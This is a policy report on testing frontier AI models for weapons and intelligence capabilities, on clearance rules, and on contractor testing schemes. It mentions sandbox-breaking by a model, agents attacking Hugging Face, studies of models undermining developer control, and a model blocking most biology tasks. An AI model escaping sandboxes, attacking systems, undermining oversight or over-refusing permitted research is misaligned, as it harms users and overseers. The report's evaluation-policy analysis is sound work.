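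A public question set is therefore likely to cover the most dangerous topics least well. A cleared tester could fill some of these gaps with questions about the steps that stopped real programmes. She could also correct the answer key, because a method that works in a textbook may have failed when a state tried it on a large scale. In that case, the public test would mark a model down for recommending a better method.

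### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers capabilities relating to making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers capabilities relating to making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Crossing a threshold changes which safeguards a model needs.

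Anthropic does not need proof of danger to act on the first threshold. In 2025, after trials with beginners, expert red-teaming and several question sets, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help, so it released the model with stricter protections. It now handles even mid-range models similarly, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Unclassified tests are enough for this kind of decision because a developer who finds worrying evidence can add protections without knowing exactly how an attacker would proceed.

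A claim that a model is not dangerous needs better evidence. For the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model to write research plans. One exercise was on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was on rare-earth elements. The AI blogger Zvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in the two exercises, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

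If the teams used all 16 hours, they did in two working days what would otherwise have taken fifteen, but none produced a plan that graders found practical. Anthropic gave more weight to the lack of practical plans and decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows how high a score would have changed the decision. The definition of CB-2 has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 includes an "updated threshold" for new biological and chemical weapons.

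Outside testers have had little visible part in these decisions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release. Their known work for Anthropic mostly concerns other risks. UK AISI ran cyber tests on Opus 5, and METR has studied how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research. For Mythos 5.1, the previous version, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk.

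Reflection AI considered whether Beam would add much danger beyond what other open models already pose. Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the human pathogen test, but only by a fraction of a point, and it refused dangerous biology requests more often than most of the others. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited".

Comparing each new open model only with the best one before it can hide a steady rise. If each release scores two points higher than the previous best, every developer can truthfully report a small difference, but after ten releases the best score will have risen by 20 points. Setting the score at which the danger becomes unacceptable requires knowing what a given score means in the real world.

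In one trial, 20 beginners each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open model. An influenza specialist marked the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points.

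Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help, but the trial's design is too weak to support this. One of the ten scores for Beam users was non-zero, so the true rate of non-zero scores could plausibly be as high as 45 per cent. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but could not show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

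In all these decisions, developers are guessing about the attacker. Anthropic attributed some of its doubts about Opus 4.5 to restricted access to information. It later judged that Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and again noted its uncertainty about weapons development. Anthropic does have some evidence from its own customers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". But a developer sees only the people who use its product. An intelligence agency may know about a group that uses a different model or none, and where that group is stuck.

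### Invented data for intelligence work

Intelligence work is harder for uncleared testers to study than biology because both the data and the methods are often secret. Anthropic avoided this problem by inventing the data for the test described in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Models must work out which social media accounts belong to the same person and whether that person would interest an investigator.

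An AI model wrote posts for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, with accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The team used this material to make 200 tasks, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. In the hard tasks, fewer clues linked the accounts and the people of interest hid more carefully. The team knew who owned each invented account, so it could mark the tasks without secret information.

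Anthropic scored the answers using F1, which penalises both wrong links and missed ones. Suppose 16 pairs of accounts belong together, and a model proposes 10 pairs, of which 8 are right. The model has found half of the real pairs, and 80 per cent of its proposals are right. F1 combines these into a score of about 0.62. Mythos Preview scored best. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones.

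Mythos Preview's speed may matter more than its score. It analyzed a typical task of about 37,000 words in about 11 minutes, while a person would need about two and a half hours just to read it. Much personal information is already public, and the cost of having analysts search through it has protected people from being found. Anthropic did not have human analysts do the same tasks, so it is unclear how accurate a trained person would have been.

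Other tests in the series used real public data. Mythos Preview located 6,000 outdoor photographs with a typical error of 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, a photo-location guessing game, had a typical error of 151 kilometres, though on different pictures. When models used a week of old Twitter posts to find where 1,697 people lived, the best had a typical error of about 20 kilometres, compared with 727 kilometres for always guessing New York. To check that the models had not memorised this public collection, the team gave them only the pseudonyms of another 185 users, and no model could place them.

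Anthropic also used simulation to test models on conventional weapons work. Models wrote software to steer a small drone into a vehicle, with 12 practice launches in each trial. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of its launches, but its hit rate was only 20 per cent across all nine settings, some of which had camouflage or decoys. The simulated camera and scenery were much simpler than real ones. Still, Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, since a real engineer could add research and test flights.

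None of this work required a clearance, and Anthropic did not report a comparison with classified data. A real intelligence service would have evidence that the invented protesters do not leave behind, such as intercepted calls. It would also know which mistakes trained people make when they hide, and whether the mistakes a language model wrote into the story resemble them. Anthropic admits that the invented posts contain repetitive, artificial phrasing. This could make linking accounts easier than in real life if each character has a verbal habit, or harder if they all sound alike. A cleared analyst with old case files could find out which.

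### Does a proxy predict the classified result?

No public study has compared the same model's results on an unclassified proxy and a matching classified test. Anthropic credits government testers with special expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how an attack might happen (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). This expertise is a good reason to expect their tests to differ from public ones, but it does not show by how much.

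The tests of Mythos come closest to a public comparison of testing with and without classified systems. UK AISI tested it on a simulated network and American agencies ran it against classified systems, but the American agencies published no score and may have tested a different version. The invented prompts that Anthropic used with the NNSA tested a filter, not Claude's knowledge of weapons.

Without such a comparison, a proxy can miss a dangerous capability or overestimate one. Charnock and colleagues call the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. Suppose a proxy has 100 public questions and flags any model that gets at least 60 right. Suppose also that a classified test has 20 questions about one step at which several real programmes failed, and that it counts a model as dangerous if it gets at least 12 right.

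The first model answers 75 public questions correctly but only 3 secret ones. It has a lot of biology knowledge but cannot help with the step that matters, so the proxy gives a false positive. The second answers only 50 public questions correctly but 14 secret ones, perhaps because it has combined hints from obscure papers, so the proxy gives a false negative.

Now suppose an agency ran both tests on 40 models, with these results.

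| | Classified test finds danger | Classified test finds no danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags the model | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Proxy clears the model | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The two tests agree on 30 of the 40 models, but a proxy that cleared every model would agree on 36. As with the nuclear classifier, it is better to look at the two kinds of error separately. The proxy in the table misses one of the four dangerous models and wrongly flags nine of the other 36. Lowering the score at which it flags a model might catch the missed one but would add false alarms.

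False positives harm legitimate users. Help Net Security reports that Fable, the public version of Mythos, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, though version 5.2 does so about 40 per cent less often than its predecessor. If the proxies behind that policy overstate the danger, many biologists are needlessly getting worse help. A false negative could do far more harm, especially with an open model like Beam, because its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

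Even an agency that ran both tests would have trouble measuring how often the proxy misses a dangerous model, because there may be very few dangerous models to test it on. A proxy that misses half of all dangerous models would still catch four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. To show with reasonable confidence that the proxy misses fewer than one in ten, the agency would have to see it catch 29 out of 29.

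Some false negatives have causes other than secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time may never get a model to show its full ability. Marking can also produce false negatives. On a SecureBio task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Reflection AI found that Beam often tried approaches outside the recognised strategies and earned little or no credit for them. Some of these approaches may not have worked, but a marking guide that lists only known methods could also miss a new one that does. A classified guide would have the same weakness if its writers had not thought of the method.

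In biology, the only publicly measured gap between a proxy and reality is the one between computer-based tests and laboratory work. Testers could learn from classified information which steps to worry about. But even an agency with all of that information would need a laboratory trial like the one in Boston, with newer models and more participants, to learn whether a current model helps people carry out those steps.

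## How far clearance rules shrink the pool of evaluators

Finding out whether an unclassified proxy gives the same answer as a classified test requires someone to run both. That person must know how to test AI models and have permission to see the classified material. The United States has millions of people with clearances, and perhaps a few hundred who test advanced AI models from outside the developers and the government. Nobody publishes a count of people in both groups, so the number has to be estimated.

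### How many people hold clearances

The most recent official count that is easy to confirm is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. That year, 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information and 2.9 million had current access to it, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs (2021). About 1.3 million of those eligible held Top Secret clearances (ClearanceJobs, 2022).

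Newer totals are less certain. In *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, a post on another job site, Jones gives 3.7 million for 2023, including 1.26 million with Top Secret, and credits a later ODNI report. Enrolment in continuous vetting, the automated record checks that have largely replaced periodic reinvestigations, gives a rough comparison. According to ClearanceJobs, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background investigations, has enrolled about 984,000 contractor employees, about a quarter of its total. That implies about 3.9 million people enrolled, but some may hold public trust positions without a clearance, so the number of cleared people could be lower.

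About 1.3 million people in the 2019 count had passed vetting but had no current task that required secrets. (The number with Top Secret is the same by coincidence.) ClearanceJobs calls such people an untapped pool and argues that a shortage of cleared workers is often a matching problem. This group might include a former military hacker who now tests AI models at a start-up, and she could regain access much faster than a newcomer could get a first clearance. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept a person whom another part of the government has already vetted, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

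### How long a clearance takes

An outside evaluator would normally apply for a clearance as a contractor's employee. ClearanceJobs reported these average times, in days, from DCSA's figures for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

At both levels, officials take longer to decide than to investigate. A scientist whose background check takes three months can expect to wait another four for a decision.

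Older figures look better partly because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. On that measure, ClearanceJobs (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret at the end of 2025. Leaving out the slowest tenth can lower an average considerably. The Performance Accountability Council reports 60 days for the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations, which include Top Secret. Investigations for all contractors' Top Secret cases average 97 days. If the two figures covered the same people, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days.

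AI researchers may be more likely than most applicants to be in that slowest tenth. Many have studied or worked in several countries or have family abroad, which gives investigators more to check.

The official processing times are also unreliable. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that the government gave 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarterly report and 92 days for the same quarter in the next, without explaining the change. GAO, Congress's auditor, has repeatedly reported problems with these data. Its December 2025 review found 86 per cent of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 per cent, according to the job-site article *What DCSA Actually Does*. A 20 per cent error in the Top Secret figure would be 49 days.

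The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work before a final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not by itself give someone access to classified information, and under the contractor rule an interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data. Agencies have until the end of fiscal year 2028 to make most preliminary decisions within 45 days for high-risk posts and 25 days for moderate-risk ones.

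The evaluator's employer needs a clearance too. DCSA aims to vet a company and its foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90 per cent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. If the company has to change its arrangements because of foreign ownership, the target is an average of 45 days. Actual times may be longer. The targets also exclude the time a group spends looking for an agency or cleared contractor to sponsor it, which could be the longest wait for a small non-profit.

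Buildings and computers have become a smaller obstacle. Small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own, according to the National Archives (2026) report of a March meeting on contractors' security. At the same meeting, an industry representative complained that nominations of contractors' staff for access to sensitive compartmented information had been stalled for more than a year. An evaluator with a new Top Secret clearance could therefore still wait a long time to read an intelligence report.

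### Citizenship and foreign ownership

Only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. Under the contractor rule, a non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills may get a limited access authorisation instead. That authorisation goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence information, so it would not help much with a classified nuclear test of an AI model.

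No one has published a figure for how many AI evaluators in the United States are citizens. The nearest evidence is a study of AI researchers in general by MacroPolo, a think tank, which looked at people whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. About 37 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, and about 38 per cent in China. A first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship, since many immigrants become citizens and some foreign students take first degrees in America. Still, the figures suggest that a citizenship rule excludes a large share of the top researchers, possibly more than half.

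Ownership rules affect even groups whose staff are all American. A company applying for a facility clearance must declare substantial foreign income and any foreign shareholder with 5 per cent or more of its voting shares. If a Canadian pension fund owned 8 per cent of a San Francisco testing firm and had a seat on its board, officials could still clear the firm, but they would probably require an agreement that kept the fund's director away from classified work. A British group would normally need an American subsidiary with similar protections.

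Nationality rules can also exclude people from testing, even when no classified information is involved. In June 2026, an export control limiting foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable 5 made Anthropic disable both models. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the shutdown lasted 19 days and customers had no warning. A developer that cannot check each user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone.

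An order like this is harder for an outside evaluator to plan for than a clearance rule. The evaluator's foreign staff lose access as soon as the order takes effect, and their American colleagues also lose it if the developer shuts the model down.

In Britain, residence often matters more than nationality. Applicants for Security Check, the clearance for regular access to SECRET material, normally need to have lived in the country for about five years. Developed Vetting usually requires ten years. A French researcher who has worked in London since 2015 may therefore qualify when a British citizen who has just returned from ten years in California may not. Some posts are reserved for British nationals, and sponsors can sometimes make exceptions on residence. Security Check generally takes weeks and Developed Vetting takes months, so a British tester without Developed Vetting would struggle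 to join a TOP SECRET test at short notice.

### The evaluators who exist

Developers have relied on a few outside groups. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies who had tested their models, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three independent groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs). METR and Apollo Research were also among the four groups OpenAI chose in November 2026 to work inside the company.

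| Evaluator | Home country | Main subject | Recent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | United States | What models can do on their own, and whether they behave as intended | Six people inside Anthropic; two planned assessments at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | United Kingdom | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people inside OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | United States | Understanding models' behaviour | Six weeks inside OpenAI from early December |
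| Goodfire | United States | Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Monitoring training runs at OpenAI |
| SecureBio | United States | Biological risk | Narrow reviews for Anthropic |
| Pattern Labs, now Irregular | Israel | Hacking and computer security | Tested OpenAI's models |
| AVERI | United States | Auditing developers' safety practices | Pilot with Google |
| Accenture | Ireland | General consultancy | Evaluator for Anthropic |

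Apart from Accenture, which does classified work through its American federal business, none of these groups is publicly known to have cleared staff. The lack of public information is only weak evidence that they have none, because advertising a facility clearance is banned. A small group may also employ a former official who is still eligible for a clearance and not announce it.

Most of the specialist groups employ dozens of people, so lending six to a developer is a serious commitment. Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, offices and access to internal systems, and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may ask for limited redactions of material such as customer data and model architecture details.

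METR's first report after that announcement shows how much a developer can withhold without classifying anything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. Its staff had read the evidence, so Anthropic's secrecy mainly limited what readers could check, whereas a classified test would also limit what evaluators could learn.

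METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Of the groups in the table, SecureBio also works on the subject closest to weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious actors, and biology is an obvious example.

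OpenAI's assignments concern whether models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them otherwise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is under discussion. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

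None of the four assignments is about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and neither is METR's published work at Anthropic on AI research. A tester can find out whether a model lies about having finished a task without access to classified information. Clearance rules therefore excluded nobody from most of the work outside evaluators were doing in late 2026, and the developer decided who got access.

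OpenAI's control over access has drawn criticism. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Zvi wrote that the new terms fell well short of this, because the assignments are brief, assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve its staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

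OpenAI's screening is a private form of vetting and is much faster than a government clearance. Transluce announced its pilot on 13 November and planned to start in early December, so unless OpenAI began checking people long before the announcement, it had only a few weeks, compared with 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. But OpenAI is also the company being tested, and a government agency could do the screening with less of a conflict of interest.

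Small teams also have trouble getting through the material once they have access. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in comments to Global Security Mag. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute.

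Demand for evaluators is also rising. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 full-time evaluators, even without any weapons testing. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators would have plenty of other work to choose over spending a year seeking a clearance for one classified project.

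### An estimate of the cleared pool

One way to estimate the size of the pool is to start with all outside evaluators and remove those who fail each condition in turn. Most of the figures in this estimate are assumptions.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified outside evaluator | Starting point | 300 | Assumed: ten groups with 30 testers each |
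| US citizen | 50% | 150 | Assumed, a little above MacroPolo's 37% for first degrees |
| Willing to apply for a clearance and accept its restrictions | 50% | 75 | Assumed |
| Employer can get a sponsor and pass the ownership rules | One in three | 25 | Assumed |
| Ready within a 30-day testing window | One in ten | 2 or 3 | Waiting time sourced (243 days); share already vetted assumed |

The willingness figure is a guess about people's preferences. A clearance application asks about money, drugs and foreign contacts, and cleared people often need official approval before publishing anything related to their classified work. An evaluator who joined a non-profit to publish may have little interest in a clearance.

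The table's figure of 25 is generous because it assumes that everyone who applies eventually gets a clearance. It also includes evaluators in every subject. If only a quarter of them worked on weapons or hacking, about six would be useful for the tests that involve classified information.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 65 per cent were citizens, three-quarters of those were willing and two-thirds of the willing had a sponsor, nearly 100 of the 300 could eventually get clearances. Using MacroPolo's figure of 37 per cent, with a quarter of those willing and one in ten of the willing sponsored, only about three could. Clearance rules therefore plausibly remove between two-thirds and 99 per cent of the pool. The estimate cannot narrow this range, but a cut of more than half seems very likely.

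The national clearance rate gives a crude check on the last row. In 2019 about 1.6 per cent of American adults were eligible to see classified information. If outside evaluators had clearances at the same rate, about five out of 300 would be cleared. Evaluators who have worked for the government would raise that number, and foreign nationals would lower it.

The conditions also differ in how easily a government could change them. If agencies sponsored every willing citizen in the table, the eventual pool would triple from 25 to 75 without a change to the law on citizenship. Faster processing would not enlarge the eventual pool, but if a clearance took less than 30 days, all 25 sponsored people could be ready in time for a test, instead of two or three.

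### Clearances and the 30-day window

Getting a Top Secret clearance takes, on average, about eight times as long as the 30 days that the voluntary cyber framework allows for government testing. At that pace, someone who applied in April 2026, when Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos, would still have been waiting in November, when the company released Mythos 5.2.

De Mooy points out that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She says about 100 organisations have approved access, with no published criteria for choosing them, and fears that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never be able to negotiate.

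The wait for a clearance would matter much less if people applied before there was a model to test. Large defence contractors do this routinely, because they nearly always have a classified contract that justifies keeping staff cleared. Officials are supposed to clear people only for a real need, and a small evaluator usually has no classified contract between tests to justify one. An agency could solve this by giving evaluators a standing contract to test models that arrive over the next few years. The reserve of outside experts that President Trump ordered in June could serve the same purpose, but there is no public sign that it includes independent AI evaluators.

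### The shortage inside government

Government testing centres can sponsor their own staff for clearances, but CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has very few staff and employs only US citizens. In September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including those for cyber and for chemistry and biology, and none was hiring.

The government hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Other staff have left too.

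The centre's budget is $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate the whole budget would pay for about 28 specialists, with nothing left for computing, contractors or travel.

The institute put the centre's resources for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, counting a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It estimated that a limited version of the centre, covering basic evaluations and standards, would need $26 million a year. Doing everything the administration has asked of it would take $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. As a share of government spending, Britain's budget for UK AISI would be equivalent to about $850 million a year in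 the United States.

Even $84 million might not buy a centre that could do all its own classified testing, because the institute's estimate assumes that agencies such as the Energy Department would help develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* includes more of the security costs. It proposes expanding the centre to between 80 and 150 technical staff, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

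Much of the difficulty is in securing the computers. To examine a model's internal workings, the centre would have to host its weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Storing questions about nuclear weapons design on the same machines would make them an even more attractive target. The proposal therefore calls for a facility that is cut off from other networks and can resist attacks by hostile states. The facility would need at most a few hundred advanced chips, a tiny fraction of the number developers use for training.

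Under the federation's plan, the centre would use classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories while its facility was being built. It would need at least 18 months to reach full capacity, so if it got the money in January 2027, it would not get there before the middle of 2028. New specialists without a clearance would also have to wait months before working with classified material, unless officials granted them interim access.

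## Whether cleared contractors solve the problem

A government with too few cleared testers on its staff can hire contractors. A private organisation that already has a facility clearance, cleared staff and approved computers could run a classified test of an AI model without most of the wait a newcomer would face. The United States does a lot of its classified work this way.

Cleared contractors are a good way to address a shortage of people allowed to see classified information, but they are a poorer replacement for outside evaluators. The government is their client when they test a model for it, and they may also be selling something to the developer.

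### Who the contractors are

Contractors already employ many of the nuclear experts whom people think of as government scientists. Triad National Security, a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organisation Battelle, runs Los Alamos. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and a group that includes the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel runs Lawrence Livermore. Scientists at these laboratories have clearances and know the relevant classified information. Anthropic names the national laboratories as partners in the NNSA's tests of Claude, so contractors probably did part of the best-documented classified test of a commercial model.

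The laboratories also study AI outside the weapons programme. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would measure how much GPT-4o could help people with biological laboratory work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a Center for AI Security Research, whose partners include the Department of Homeland Security and two military research agencies. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the centre uses a tool, Lantern, to evaluate attacks on AI models and was preparing another, Photon, to assess large numbers of models. Edmon Begoli, its director, wanted faster tools because people take months to assess a system that an agency may need to start using within a month.

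Much of the AI testing that cleared contractors do is meant to find weaknesses in systems that agencies want to use, which is different from evaluating dangerous capabilities. An engineer who can make a power station's AI monitor miss a fault may not know how to test whether a chatbot could teach virology to a beginner.

Sixteen of the seventeen national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, and two non-profits, RAND and MITRE, run others. The government funds each centre under agreements of up to five years and gives it unusual access to official information. In return, procurement rules require the centre to work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and stay out of most competitions for ordinary contracts.

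RAND and MITRE have both published AI model tests that required no classified information. In January 2024, RAND reported on an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, though the chatbots were much weaker than today's. In February 2025, MITRE researchers published a method for testing how much language models could help with hacking. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90 per cent of their multiple-choice questions on attackers' methods.

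Scale AI has the most visible testing role of the commercial firms. According to Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), the company has worked with leading developers since 2023 and became a partner of the US government's AI testing centre in February 2025. Scale builds the benchmarks and runs the technical tests, and the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. The DualChem chemistry test came out of this partnership. Scale also says it has worked similarly with the governments of Britain, South Korea and other countries.

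That division of work roughly reverses the one in the NNSA's project with Anthropic, in which cleared specialists asked the questions and judged the answers. Scale also has military customers, and in February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office chose it to work out how to test language models for military use. Large defence firms have published little about testing commercial models.

There is no public record of a contractor running a whole classified dangerous-capability evaluation of a commercial model by itself. But governments have used private computer security testers for decades, and some of those testers work on secret systems.

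### American product testing since the 1980s

In the 1980s, the NSA evaluated commercial computer products itself, using published criteria known as the Orange Book. It did not charge vendors, but evaluations were so slow that a product could be nearly obsolete by the time it got a rating. Private laboratories took over in stages during the late 1990s. Under an interim scheme, a laboratory belonging to the defence contractor SAIC evaluated Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0. NT 4.0 got its rating in December 1999, more than three years after its release and a few months before its successor went on sale.

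The NSA and NIST founded the permanent scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, in 1997. A vendor pays a NIST-accredited laboratory to test its product against public criteria, and government validators check the laboratory's work before they issue a certificate. The NSA kept control of the equipment that encrypts classified information and still helped evaluate products meant to resist the most capable attackers.

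Hiring laboratories did not solve the government's staffing problem. GAO reported in 2006 that the partnership had lost validators, which could delay certificates. It also found that the scheme lacked measures of its effectiveness, so it was hard to tell how much safer the certified products were. Contractors running a classified AI test would need similar supervision, from officials who understand both the secret subject and AI testing.

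Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, argued in his textbook *Security Engineering* that vendors who choose and pay their own evaluator will look for the most lenient one. AI developers who choose their outside evaluators could do the same.

The NSA could hand the testing of ordinary products to laboratories because the work required no secrets. The criteria were public, and the vendor supplied the design documents. Testing whether a model can write malicious code for a simulated network is similar. Testing Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons is more like testing encryption equipment, which the NSA kept for itself, because the tester would have to know things that the government does not want to spread.

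### Britain's CHECK and CBEST schemes

Under the CHECK scheme, private companies try to break into British public-sector systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on computer security, runs the scheme. It covers central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure, according to the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*. The partnership with industry came about because demand for these tests had outgrown the existing supply, according to *Find the answers, start the journey*, a guide from The Cyber Scheme, which examines testers.

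CHECK is a better precedent for classified AI testing than the American laboratories because its testers work inside systems that may hold secrets. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), every member of a test team must have at least Security Check clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Team leaders need a more senior title. Customers can require higher clearance, such as Developed Vetting for a TOP SECRET system.

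Under the NCSC's rules, a company that knows a test will not help the customer understand its weaknesses must also explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer goes ahead anyway, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. An equivalent rule for AI testing would leave a written record if, for example, an agency told a contractor to skip the biology questions a model was most likely to answer well.

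The NCSC assesses companies when they join its CHECK scheme and then samples their work at random, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). Companies must submit their reports on systems below SECRET, so the NCSC can sample from those. For systems at SECRET and above, the customer keeps the report and shows it to the NCSC on request. This makes routine checking harder for the most sensitive work, and classified AI tests would probably have the same problem.

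Outsiders cannot tell how good the testers are, because the results of the quality checks stay between the NCSC and each company. The NCSC uses the reports to study trends but has promised never to publicly criticise a customer by name. This confidentiality is sensible for a list of security flaws in a hospital's network, but it would be much less satisfactory for tests of an AI model that millions of people use.

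The guide also warns buyers that the NCSC has not assessed any company's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control equipment, and tells them to verify suppliers' claims themselves. An AI model is specialist technology too, and a qualified, cleared penetration tester may never have evaluated one. The guide adds that the NCSC does not sponsor every tester's clearance, so buyers must confirm that clearances are valid and should allow plenty of time, because the teams that answer these queries are short of resources.

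CHECK membership is free, but companies pay for security certification and their staff's professional titles. The scheme accepts applications only when it needs more companies, and an invited company then has four weeks to apply, according to The Cyber Scheme. A government could set up a similar list of approved AI testers, but it would first need an agreed way to judge their competence. Britain's titles for penetration testers rest on an established profession with its own examinations, and dangerous-capability evaluation has nothing comparable.

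The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have used a different scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The bank or insurer under test hires two independent companies. One studies who might attack the firm and how, and the other simulates an attack on the firm's live systems. Regulators oversee the exercise, approve its scope and receive the results.

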